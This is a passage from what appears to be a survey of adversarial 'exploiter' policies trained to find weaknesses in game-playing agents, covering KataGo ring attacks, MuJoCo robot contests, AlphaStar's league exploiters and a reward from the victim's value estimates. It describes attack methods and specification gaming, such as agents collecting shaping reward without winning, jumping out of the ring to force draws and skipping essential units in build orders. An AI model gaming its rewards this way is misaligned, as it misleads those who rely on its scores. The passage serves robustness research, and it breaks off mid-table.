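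When Tseng and colleagues turned the rule on during round 4, exploiter 4's win rate in training fell, presumably because the victim was playing better. Its second attempt at the 64-visit victim was therefore harder than its first, so the rise from 3% to 5% may understate its improvement. The researchers narrowed the gap for the first ring exploiter against the December 2023 network by turning on this rule and a setting that makes KataGo's search favour moves that might turn out unexpectedly well.

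The gap between training and evaluation win rates can also move the curriculum forward too soon. The team trained a KataGo-style agent with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, to see whether it would be immune to ring attacks. The exploiter trained against it started from the original cyclic exploiter and had reached a victim with 1,024 visits after 262 GPU-days. But its win rate was about 14 percentage points higher in training than in evaluation. At that rate, an exploiter that just meets a 75% threshold in training would win only about 61% of its evaluation games against the same victim.

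Tseng and colleagues matched the settings more closely and returned this exploiter to 256 visits. It advanced to higher visit counts again and eventually won 78% of its games against the transformer agent at 65,536 visits. They made the same kind of change for exploiter 9 after noticing that its win rate was rising in training but it was not getting stronger in tests.

Training against a weaker version of the victim doesn't invalidate the final score if the test uses the victim's full match settings. But the score may be lower than it could have been, because the exploiter spent its training on mistakes that the stronger version doesn't make. A score can also overstate how vulnerable the victim is in general. The exploiter that opens by passing relies on one setting for its attack as Black, so its win rate applies only to KataGo with that setting.

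### KataGo since the 2024 attacks

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift exploiter and the first of the two ring exploiters to its training. By May, the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the first ring exploiter's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the second ring exploiter against the May network. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when they stopped training it because of the cost.

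Results against old exploiters are hard to interpret. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional layers, which mostly process nearby points together, with transformer layers. On 24 games from the original ring attack, the mixed network had an "attack probability" of 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. That suggests the mixed network recognizes these rings better. However, the games came from an exploiter that had never trained against it, so they are weak evidence of how often a new exploiter could win.

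KataGo has since adopted transformers, and its official training is running well on the new models, according to a September 2026 update from the project. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its notice *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Better reading could make ring attacks harder, but the transformer agent that Tseng and colleagues trained was still vulnerable to them. That agent was trained on a much smaller scale than KataGo's, so the result may not hold for the new networks. Nobody appears to have published results from an exploiter trained against them.

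Recent games against people don't fill this gap. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by protecting that lead with careful, ordinary play. A win with a handicap gives no lower bound on KataGo's exploitability in an even game.

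The former world champion Ke Jie made a more relevant claim the following month. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that people can now beat top Go programs by playing messy, apparently foolish moves. He said they learned this method from weak programs built to defeat strong ones. The method resembles that of the earlier exploiters, but he gave no KataGo version, number of visits or win rate. Training an exploiter against one of the new transformer networks could produce those figures, although a low score from a single run would leave the same doubt as the failures of exploiters 5, 6 and 8.

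## Simulated robots, and rewards that lead the exploiter to rare states

Exploiters for simulated robots take much less compute to train than exploiters for Go. Gleave and colleagues trained each of theirs in about eight hours on four processor cores, so they could make five attempts against every victim. Other researchers have since tried new rewards and new inputs in the same contests, often against the same victims.

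### Four contests

The contests and the victims come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). All four take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which each agent controls the joints of a robot body:

- In Kick and Defend, a humanoid victim takes a penalty kick and the exploiter keeps goal.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid victim runs for a finish line and the exploiter tries to stop it.
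- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids try to knock each other down in a ring.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged bodies.

The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps of self-play. Each exploiter trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Gleave and colleagues plotted the median, best and worst of the five runs against each victim, but the win rates they quote come from the best run, tested over 1,000 games.

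In You Shall Not Pass, the best exploiter won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal opponent that had trained alongside the victim. The exploiters also won more often than normal opponents against most victims in Kick and Defend. They did about as well as normal opponents in Sumo Humans and poorly in Sumo Ants.

The 86% shows that the victim and its training partner had not reached an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its play. It does not directly measure exploitability, because the two sides have different tasks and nobody knows how often a perfect blocker would stop a perfect runner.

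Sparse wins were a smaller problem here than in chess. A running humanoid can fall over without much help, while a strong chess program rarely loses by accident. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so an untrained exploiter probably loses almost every game at first. But a game lasts at most 500 steps, so 20 million steps contain at least 40,000 games, and even a 0.1% chance of winning would produce about 40 wins to learn from.

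### Winning without standing up

In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, the exploiters never stood up. They lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the victims stumbled or failed to score. To test whether seeing the exploiter caused this, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner in You Shall Not Pass a fixed, typical starting position in place of the exploiter's real position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the exploiter that had been beating it 86% of the time. Blinding made the runner worse against the normal opponent.

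They then trained the runner further against this exploiter, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. New exploiters trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them. The new exploiters also beat the original runner, so it had a second weakness that the first exploiter had not used, much as KataGo had a deeper weakness than its early passing.

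In Sumo Humans, a player that falls over loses immediately, so the exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. Better policies evidently existed against those two, but poor optimization may not be the only cause of the low scores. The normal sumo agents' networks had a memory of earlier steps, which the exploiters' simpler networks lacked.

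Gleave and colleagues suggest that the ant victims were harder to exploit because the exploiter can influence fewer of the numbers they observe (15 describe an ant exploiter's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's). This is plausible, but the two bodies also differ in other ways, such as the ant's four legs making it harder to topple. The researchers had also tuned their training settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, so those settings may not have suited the ant exploiters.

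### What a reward for standing would have done

Bansal and colleagues gave their agents a shaped reward at first, because an agent that cannot walk will almost never win by chance. They faded it out with the formula

reward at step t = α s + (1 − α) R

where s is the shaped reward for that step and R is the reward for the result, which is zero until the last step. The factor α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. This usually took up 10–15% of training.

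For comparison, they trained other agents on the full shaped reward throughout, plus a reward for the contest's result. Agents whose shaped reward had faded out clearly beat these in the sumo contests and in both roles of Kick and Defend. Among the agents that kept the shaped reward, the sumo agents had mostly learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, the goalkeeper had learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

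The size of the rewards explains much of this. A humanoid in the sumo contest earned 5 points for every step it stayed standing and 1,000 for winning, so standing for 200 steps earned as much as a win. As with the Go exploiter that stalled, training could raise the agent's reward without making it win more.

Longer training does not seem to explain the advantage of fading out the shaped reward. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents at intervals throughout training, over 800 games each time, and found that the agents with the permanent shaped reward also learned more slowly. However, both kinds of agent learned through self-play, and nobody ran the same comparison with exploiters facing a fixed victim.

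For an exploiter, the same shaped reward could do more harm. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass earned 5 points per step for standing and lost 5 for lying down. Before any discount on later rewards, 200 steps on the ground would earn 2,000 fewer points than 200 steps standing, a gap as large as the one between the rewards for winning and losing. A permanent reward of this kind would have discouraged the exploit that won 86% of games.

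Fading the reward out would eventually remove the penalty, but by then the exploiter might have settled into ordinary blocking. The original schedule would also have been far too slow, because 500 rounds of 409,600 steps take about 205 million steps, ten times the exploiter's whole budget. Another part of the blocker's shaped reward grew with the runner's distance from the finish line. That part alone might have helped an exploiter make progress without favouring any particular way of stopping the runner.

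### Rewarding the victim's losses

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed what the exploiter tries to maximize. Let V_e be the total reward that the exploiter can expect from a policy and V_v the total that the victim can expect against it. The usual objective is to maximize

V_e

and the new objective is to maximize

V_e − V_v

In a zero-sum game, V_v = −V_e, so the new objective is just 2V_e and has the same best policy. The two objectives differ when a result is bad for both players or when the game gives extra rewards that do not come at the opponent's expense. Both happen in the robot contests under their original rewards:

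| Result | Exploiter's reward | Victim's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo: exploiter wins | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sumo: draw | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Sumo: exploiter loses | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: blocks, still standing | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: blocks, lying down | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: runner gets through | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

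An exploiter that maximizes only its own reward gains no more from a draw in sumo than from a loss. The new objective places a draw halfway between a loss and a win. For a blocker on the ground, it raises the value of a successful block from halfway up the scale to three quarters of the way up.

To train this exploiter, Guo and colleagues used a second network to predict the victim's future reward. Each update makes an action more probable if it helps the exploiter more than it helps the victim, but can change the policy only by a limited amount. A simpler version with the same objective, but no theoretical guarantee that each update would improve it, did worse than the original attack in every game except You Shall Not Pass.

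Over six pairs of runs, the new method raised the exploiter's win rate by an average of 24 percentage points in You Shall Not Pass, 15 in Sumo Humans and 8 in Kick and Defend. The standard deviation of the gain across pairs was about 9 points in the first two contests. The win rate rose most in a small-map version of StarCraft II, from 31% to 98%. Players there also earn rewards for gathering resources, so an exploiter can do well on its own reward without hindering the victim. Minimizing only the victim's reward failed completely in StarCraft II, probably because the exploiter has to build an army before it can interfere.

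Both methods used the same training settings and about 35 million steps in the robot contests, so extra training steps don't explain the gains, although the new method took about 1.4 times as long to run because of its extra network. The choice of victims may have inflated the gains, however. Where several victims were available, Guo and colleagues chose the one that did best against an exploiter trained by the original method. This is a good way to find victims that only look safe, but it also puts the original method at a disadvantage.

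### Ants that jump out of the ring

In Sumo Ants, the new objective barely changed the exploiter's win rate, but it added about 37 percentage points to the share of games the exploiter won or drew. Guo and colleagues found that the exploiter had learned to jump out of the ring, because the game is a draw when a player falls without touching its opponent.

These draws don't show whether the victim is weak. The exploiter could get the same result against a perfect opponent if it jumped before the opponent reached it. Blinding the victim made almost no difference, which fits this explanation.

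Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, later ran both methods against an ant victim and included a normal opponent for comparison:

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Score with a draw as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 39% | 17% | 47.5% |
| Exploiter, own reward only | 10% | 31% | 25.5% |
| Exploiter, difference in rewards | 2% | 79% | 41.5% |

Both exploiters did worse than an existing agent. All three scores are below 50%, so none of them proves a weakness in the victim. The jump is probably a local optimum for the exploiter that maximizes the difference. It is easy to learn and avoids most losses, while an early attempt to fight would lose more often.

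### Four bonuses for exploration

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, kept the win-or-lose objective and added an exploration bonus. They argue that earlier exploiters searched badly because they varied their play only by adding random noise to their actions. The researchers tried four bonuses:

| Bonus | Quantity to maximize | What it encourages |
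|---|---|---|
| State coverage | −Σ d ln d | Spreading current games evenly over many states |
| Policy coverage | −Σ ρ ln ρ | Reaching states that have been rare throughout training |
| Risk | −Σ d × distance to s* | Keeping the victim close to a chosen state s* |
| Divergence | Σ d × KL(π, m) | Acting differently from earlier versions of the exploiter |

Here d is the share of time that the current exploiter's games spend in each state, and ρ is the sum of those shares over all versions so far. The current exploiter's policy is π, m is a network that imitates its earlier versions, and KL measures how much the action probabilities of π and m differ. Zheng and colleagues set s* to the victim's starting state, so the risk bonus rewards the exploiter for keeping the victim near that state.

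Robot states consist of continuous measurements, so the exploiter never visits exactly the same one twice. The method therefore estimates how rare a state is from its distance to nearby recorded states. State coverage uses only states from the latest batch of games. Policy coverage uses states from all past games, so the exploiter gains little by returning to states it visited long ago.

The exploiter maximizes its ordinary objective plus τ times the bonus. The weight τ starts at 1 and then follows

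τ = 1/(1 + λ), new λ = old λ − η × (change in the win rate)

where η sets the speed of adjustment, λ starts at zero and cannot become negative. It follows that λ always equals η times the gap between the exploiter's best win rate so far and its current one. With η = 10, an exploiter that has dropped from 60% to 50% has λ = 1, which halves the weight of the bonus. If it recovers to 60%, the bonus returns to full strength.

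This differs from the fixed schedule that Bansal and colleagues used. The bonus stays at full weight while the exploiter is improving and shrinks when exploration seems to be lowering its win rate. Measured win rates are noisy, so a lucky early peak can keep the weight low for a long time.

Policy coverage with this adjustment raised the win rate from 60% to 84% in You Shall Not Pass and from 47% to 57% in Kick and Defend. The You Shall Not Pass blocker trained this way intercepted the runner, while the one trained without a bonus collapsed and lay still.

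In two-player contests, the bonus has one part for the exploiter's states and another for the victim's. Going by Zheng and colleagues' formula, removing the victim's part lowered the win rate back to 60%, while removing the exploiter's part did little harm. The exploiter apparently benefited from putting the victim in unfamiliar situations, and trying new positions for its own body was not enough.

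The exploiters in these two contests may not have had equal amounts of training. Zheng and colleagues mention that the best performance with the adjustable weight required an eightfold increase in samples. If that applied here, some of the 24-point gain could have come from longer training. Training the no-bonus exploiter for the same number of steps would show whether it did.

### Victims that had looked robust

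Zheng and colleagues also attacked single robots with no opponent. The exploiter makes small changes to the victim's sensor readings and tries to make the victim fall or slow down. Several of the victims had been trained to withstand such changes. One defence, ATLA-SA, alternates between training the victim and training an attacker, and penalizes the victim for reacting strongly to small changes. Another, WocaR, estimates the worst reward an attacker could cause and trains the victim to improve it.

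The table gives the victim's average reward, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The earlier attack, SA-RL, also uses reinforcement learning but has no exploration bonus.

| Victim | No attack | Earlier attack | Best of the four bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, ATLA-SA | 3,842 | 3,508 | 2,868 |
| Ant, ATLA-SA | 5,359 | 3,125 | 2,611 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 3,616 | 1,850 | 1,646 |
| Walker, WocaR | 4,156 | 2,871 | 2,740 |
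| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 |

The first row is the clearest case of a victim that had looked safer than it was. The earlier attack reduced its reward by only 9%, while the new one reduced it by 25%. The new attacks reduced the WocaR victims' rewards by 34% to 54%, but the earlier attack, which used no bonus, had already reduced them by 29% to 49%.

Taking the best of four bonuses also gives the new method four chances to the earlier attack's one. Its best bonus did better than the earlier attack against 15 of 22 victims. Policy coverage alone did better against 13, equally well against two and worse against seven, often by small amounts. Running the earlier attack four times with different seeds would have made the comparison fairer.

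The bonuses helped much more when the exploiter was rewarded only for making the victim fail its task. A walking robot scored 0.95 without an attack and 0.85 against the earlier method, which made it look almost immune. An exploiter trained with the risk bonus lowered that score to −0.04 within half a million steps. The earlier attack had a budget of 5 million, so longer training cannot explain the result. Both exploiters could make the same changes to the sensor readings, so the difference is probably almost all optimization shortfall.

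No single bonus worked on every task. The policy-coverage bonus cut a running robot's score from 0.98 to 0.04, but the risk bonus had no effect on it. A four-legged robot navigating four rooms scored 0.74 when the exploiter had the risk bonus and 0.34 when it had no bonus, so the risk bonus made the attack weaker. Adjusting the bonus's weight lowered the robot's score to 0.22, which suggests that the bonus had been drawing the exploiter away from its real objective.

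The adjustment could also make a good attack worse. In the walking task where the risk bonus had reached −0.04, the best result with an adjustable weight was 0.80. An exploiter may briefly do worse while learning something new, and reducing the bonus then could send it back to its old behaviour. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage, which had the best average of the four, and then trying the others.

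### Predicting the victim's next action

Bui and colleagues gave the exploiter a prediction of the victim's next action at each step, along with its usual observations. The prediction comes from a network that learns to imitate the victim. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the imitation from the real victim, and its feedback is used to improve the imitator. A second version of the method also trains the imitator to reduce the exploiter's reward, so that the exploiter practises with predictions of a slightly tougher opponent. In both versions, the exploiter is trained to maximize the difference in rewards.

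| Exploiter | Kick and Defend: wins | You Shall Not Pass: wins | Sumo Humans: wins | Sumo Humans: draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 48% | 56% | 22% | 39% |
| Difference in rewards | 80% | 68% | 36% | 41% |
| With imitator | 85% | 58% | 73% | 15% |
| With tougher imitator | 89% | 67% | 72% | 15% |

The largest gain was in Sumo Humans. With draws counted as half a win, the exploiter that maximized only its own reward scored 41.5%, too low to show a weakness in the victim. Changing the objective raised the score to 56.5%, and adding the imitator raised it to 80.5%. The lower bound on the victim's exploitability rose from -8.5 to 30.5 percentage points, although the victim stayed the same.

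Prediction probably helped because a sumo exploiter has to react to the victim. Bui and colleagues say theirs kneels on both knees and dodges the victim's attacks. When they hid the victim from the exploiters' ordinary observations, the win rate of the exploiter without an imitator fell from 36% to 1%. The exploiter with an imitator fell only from 73% to 69%, because it still received the imitator's forecasts.

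In You Shall Not Pass, the exploiter without an imitator won 65% of games even when it could not see the victim, almost as many as when it could. It wins mainly by lying in the right place, so knowing the victim's next step helps it little.

All methods had the same reported settings, including 35 million steps of exploiter training, but the imitator also learns from its own simulated games against the exploiter, and these may come on top of the 35 million. The imitator may also give the exploiter extra information. Each robot normally observes its own joint speeds but only the positions of its opponent's joints. The imitator receives the victim's state, so its predictions could reveal something about the victim's speed that the exploiter can't observe. Part of the improvement in Sumo Humans may therefore come from closing a representation gap. Training an ordinary exploiter with access to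 the victim's joint speeds, but no imitator, would show how large that part is.

### Reading the victim's network

An exploiter doesn't have to predict the victim's behaviour if it can read the victim's network. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. At every step, the exploiter could see one or more of the following:

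- the probabilities that the victim gives to its possible actions, which hint at what will happen next
- the victim's estimate of its own future reward, which is roughly the negative of what the exploiter can expect
- the activity in the last hidden layer of the victim's network, which summarizes how it represents the game.

They trained four types of exploiter against 20 victims. Three types saw different parts of this information, and the fourth saw none. All three informed types learned faster and finished with better results than the uninformed one. Differences this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.006 for the exploiters that saw action probabilities and reward estimates, and about 0.00001 for those that saw only the hidden layer).

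Of the comparisons for the three kinds of remedy, this one controls best for training budget, because every exploiter trained for 50 million steps. They also all received the same shaped reward, which gave a tenth of a point for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the field.

In principle, the extra inputs gave the exploiter no new information. Both teams observe the same picture of the field, and the victim's network calculates everything from it. An exploiter with a large enough network could do the same calculations, so the best possible result against each victim is the same with or without access. The uninformed exploiters fell short because their training did not find an equally good policy, or because their networks were too small to reproduce the victim's calculations alongside their own. It also follows that an informed exploiter's score is a valid lower bound on exploitability,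 even if real opponents could never look inside the victim.

The victims may have been unusually well suited to this method. Casper and colleagues penalized them for random play during the second half of training, and an exploiter learns more from a victim's action probabilities when the victim nearly always takes its most likely action. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that the method works with any type of observation and action. A later version of the work, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), extends the method to language models that generate text.

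### The first attack in later experiments

Three of the later works retrained the original type of exploiter for You Shall Not Pass as a baseline. None of their baselines came close to the original result:

| Experiment | Normal opponent | Original method | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 47% | 86% | – |
| Guo and colleagues | 40% | 52% | 74% |
| Bui and colleagues | 38% | 56% | 68% |
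| Zheng and colleagues | – | 60% | 84% |

In each experiment, the newer method clearly won. Bui and colleagues also independently confirmed that maximizing the difference in rewards works better than maximizing the exploiter's own reward. But no newer method matched the 86% that the original reached with 20 million steps, even though two of the later experiments used 35 million.

Choosing the best of five runs could explain part of the difference. The later baselines may also have trained on the contest's own rewards, which give a blocker a smaller reward for succeeding on the ground than for succeeding on its feet. Gleave and colleagues gave their exploiter the full reward in both cases.

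The test conditions probably differed as well. The normal opponent won 47% of 1,000 games in the original experiment and 38% of 1,000 in the one by Bui and colleagues, a difference too large to be chance if both used the same pair of agents. Even so, most of the 30-point gap between the two results for the original method remains unexplained.

Bansal and colleagues released only one trained runner for this contest, so all four experiments probably attacked the same victim. If so, the oldest and simplest of these methods gives the highest known lower bound on the runner's weakness, and some of the apparent progress since then comes from comparisons with weak baselines. Testing the original exploiter under the newer conditions, without retraining it, would show how much of the apparent progress comes from those comparisons.

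## StarCraft II and For Honor exploiters trained with resets and denser rewards

The robot exploiters attacked victims that had finished training, whereas exploiters in league training help train the victim. A main agent learns to beat a growing pool of opponents, while exploiters learn to beat the main agent. A frozen copy of each exploiter joins the pool, the main agent practises against it, and the exploiter looks for another weakness. If the exploiters miss a weakness, the main agent gets little practice defending it, and it can remain in the finished agent.

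Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used this method to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only the enemy units near their own. AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before the game is won or lost. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

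### How AlphaStar's exploiters train

The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. Three main exploiters attacked the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole pool. A main exploiter trains as follows:

1. Start from a network that imitates human players. It learned from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then from 16,000 wins by much stronger ones.
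2. Play against the current main agents. If the chance of winning is below 20%, play some games against older saved versions of them instead.
3. Learn from wins and losses, with a penalty for action probabilities that differ from those of the human-trained network.
4. Add a frozen copy to the pool after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps.
5. Go back to the human-trained network and start again.

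At AlphaStar's training speed of about 50,000 steps per second, 4 billion steps take 22 hours. Each main exploiter therefore made at least 47 attempts in the 44 days of training. A league exploiter's attempt ends when it beats every player in the pool in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps. It then has only a 25% chance of returning to the human-trained network.

Vinyals and colleagues write that an exploiter plays older opponents "half of the time" when it wins too rarely, which probably means in half of its games. DI-engine's open-source version of the league, *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, switches to an older opponent every time the win rate is below the threshold.

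The main agents keep learning while the exploiters attack them, so an exploiter's win rate can fall even if the exploiter plays as well as before.

### Easier opponents, human strategies and fresh starts

The older opponents deal with sparse wins. If the exploiter beats an older version with probability x, it chooses that version with a probability proportional to

x(1 − x)

This is the variance of a single game's result, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It is zero when the exploiter always wins or always loses, and highest when it wins half the time. If the exploiter won 5%, 50% and 90% of its games against three older versions, it would play them in about 12%, 65% and 23% of these games. The curriculum adjusts as the exploiter improves, whereas the researchers who attacked KataGo had to choose the order of victims in advance.

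The human-trained network helps with unexplored strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building air units without knowing how to use them, it will lose more often, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. The human-trained network can already build every unit in the game.

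Agents that started from human play improved much more when reinforcement learning also penalized them for departing from it. Vinyals and colleagues rated several versions of the main agent on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" bot scores 418. Reinforcement learning without human data reached only 149. The human-trained network scored 936 before any reinforcement learning, 1,020 after it, and 1,400 when the penalty was added. These ratings are for main agents, but exploiters also have to find complicated strategies.

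However, the penalty could keep exploiters from finding weaknesses that only a very unusual strategy would exploit. The Go exploiters avoided this risk by starting from random weights.

Resets help exploiters escape local optima. An exploiter that wins with an early attack will mostly refine that attack, but after a reset it can develop a different strategy. By then, the main agent has practised against a frozen copy of the exploiter, so the old attack should work less well. This resembles patching KataGo and running the attack again, except that the league does it automatically.

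The exploiters seem to have found varied strategies. Among the saved agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, compared with about 200 that involved only main agents.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested smaller leagues on one map with one race, for up to 10 billion steps:

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
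|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other and each uses its best mixture of agents. A league scores low if the other league can counter every mixture it might use. Exploiters clearly helped on both measures, although they also required more computation. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the resets, the older opponents and the human-trained starting point.

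Vinyals and colleagues also tested how well the learning method could exploit a fixed victim, a random mixture of ten early league exploiters. The new agent won 82% of its games against this mixture. Its training included a value function, a network that predicts the result of the game, which could see both players' units. When the network could see only the agent's side, the win rate fell to 22%.

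The value function is used only during training, so both agents had the same information and the same type of network when choosing their actions. The 60-point difference in their win rates is therefore optimization shortfall. In a symmetric game, an 82% win rate shows an exploitability of at least 32 percentage points, while a 22% win rate gives a lower bound of minus 28, which is uninformative.

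Giving the value function both players' views helps because the agent's own view can be the same before a win or a loss, depending on what the opponent has hidden. When the hidden army is part of the input, the value function's estimates can show whether the agent lost because of its latest action or because it was already far behind.

Changing the learning rule also raised the win rate from 73% to 82%. The new rule gives the agent credit for a promising sequence of actions even if it later makes a mistake and loses. When the agent chooses a worse-than-average action, the rule replaces the rest of the game from that point with the value function's prediction. The agent can therefore learn more from lost games, which matters most when wins are rare.

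### When exploiters stop beating the main agent

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also improved against 17 test strategies that the league had not trained on. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own version of the league, described in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They suspected that the exploiters were losing the ability to find weaknesses because free exploration becomes too difficult against a strong agent.

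Human players had already found weaknesses in AlphaStar. Huang and colleagues point to published games in which Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, where a player builds defensive towers near the opponent's base early in the game. The 17 test strategies had included a cannon rush, so good results against them evidently didn't guarantee a sound defence. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional player Grzegorz Komincz also says he can still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

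But the exploiters may have used the cannon rush against the main agent in training. Huang and colleagues also found that AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building, so the main agent may have failed to learn a defence because it noticed the towers too late.

Comparing two leagues gives stronger evidence of a large remaining weakness. Huang and colleagues trained their version of AlphaStar and an improved league, ROA-Star, for ten days each on the same hardware. They then tested each final main agent against every saved agent from both leagues. AlphaStar's main agent won 1% of its 100 games against its toughest opponent, which implies an exploitability of about 49 percentage points. ROA-Star's main agent won 44% against its toughest opponent.

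Huang and colleagues don't identify the opponent AlphaStar did worst against. If it came from ROA-Star, AlphaStar's own exploiters probably missed a weakness that agents from another league could use. ROA-Star's agents also learned to scout and to predict their opponent's strategy, so better exploiters account for only part of the difference.

### When resets come too soon

A reset discards whatever progress the exploiter has made. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. Matching AlphaStar's step limit would have taken more than ten days per exploiter attempt, so they capped attempts at 153 million steps, about a twenty-sixth of that limit. With so few steps, exploiters that reset to the network trained on human games could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and the problem grew worse over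 time.

A low win rate in such a league is weak evidence about the main agent's weaknesses. A short time limit could also have ended the ring attack on KataGo before its breakthrough.

Han and colleagues started some exploiters from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent, choosing the one closest to 50%. If no earlier exploiter was in that range, the new one started from the human-trained network. This preserved progress but made the exploiter more likely to stay with the same strategy. To add variety, other exploiters started from six networks, each trained further on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy.

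In half of the resets, ROA-Star assigns the exploiter a build order (a list of units and buildings to produce) that the main agent has had trouble following. Unlike an exploration bonus, this directs the exploiter to a complete strategy taken from human games.

AlphaStar's original reward for following a build order compared the whole target list with what the agent had built. Huang and colleagues found that agents could score well by producing the common units and skipping the essential ones. They changed the reward to count correct items only up to the first mistake, and added a training signal towards the item that should have come next. In tests on six unusual build orders, agents with the original reward never produced the last item correctly after 400 million steps. Agents trained with the new method did so in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had got every earlier item right.

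These exploiters still depend on someone having recorded the strategy. Against three professionals, ROA-Star led at first, but its win rate fell as the players studied its games and tried new ideas. It won 10 of 20 games against each of two players and 12 of 20 against the third.

Sometimes a trained exploiter does worse than a very simple strategy. *Learning to Contest* (2026) used a league to train agents that share a resource and can contest the claims of an opponent who takes too much. The agents looked safest against a trained exploiter when contests were most wasteful. But at high levels of waste, an opponent that claimed the resource every time gained more than the trained exploiter, which could be deterred. Almost any network can represent "always claim", so the exploiter probably scored lower because training failed to find the better strategy. Testing a few hand-written strategies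 alongside the exploiter would take little effort and would reveal this kind of failure.

### A reward from the victim's own estimates

AlphaStar's exploiters had no reward for gaining an advantage during a game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, supply one from the victim's own estimates. Their main agents learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and they usually choose the action with the highest estimate. In a zero-sum game, a state that is bad for the victim is good for the exploiter. The exploiter's reward for each action is therefore

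r′ = r − αγ(1 − d) max Q_v(s′, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the state after the exploiter's action, and max Q_v is the victim's value estimate for its best action in s′. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.995 slightly discounts later rewards. The flag d is 1 if the game has ended and 0 otherwise, so the exploiter gets only the ordinary reward on the final step.

In the fighting game For Honor, a win was worth 10, a loss −10, and α was 0.01. If the victim's best estimate is 6 after the exploiter attacks and −2 after the exploiter dodges, the attack earns −0.01 × 0.995 × 6 ≈ −0.06 and the dodge earns about 0.02. A reward for the final result alone would give zero for both. The exploiter can therefore start to prefer the dodge before it has won a game.

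Positive rewards during the game could encourage an exploiter to prolong it, so Bairamian and colleagues subtract the size of the worst possible reward, 10 in For Honor, to keep the extra reward from ever exceeding zero. If α and γ apply to this amount too, the attack earns about −0.16 and the dodge −0.08. The dodge is still better by the same amount, but every extra step now lowers the exploiter's total reward. When the victim's estimate is zero, 200 extra steps subtract about 20 points before discounting, as much as the difference between winning and losing. A struggling exploiter might then gain by losing quickly, although the For Honor exploiters still learned to win.

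### Training time and results

Bairamian and colleagues compared methods over equal wall-clock time, because calculating the victim's estimates takes extra computation. The standard exploiter learned only from the final result.

| Game | Victim | Training time | Result of the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
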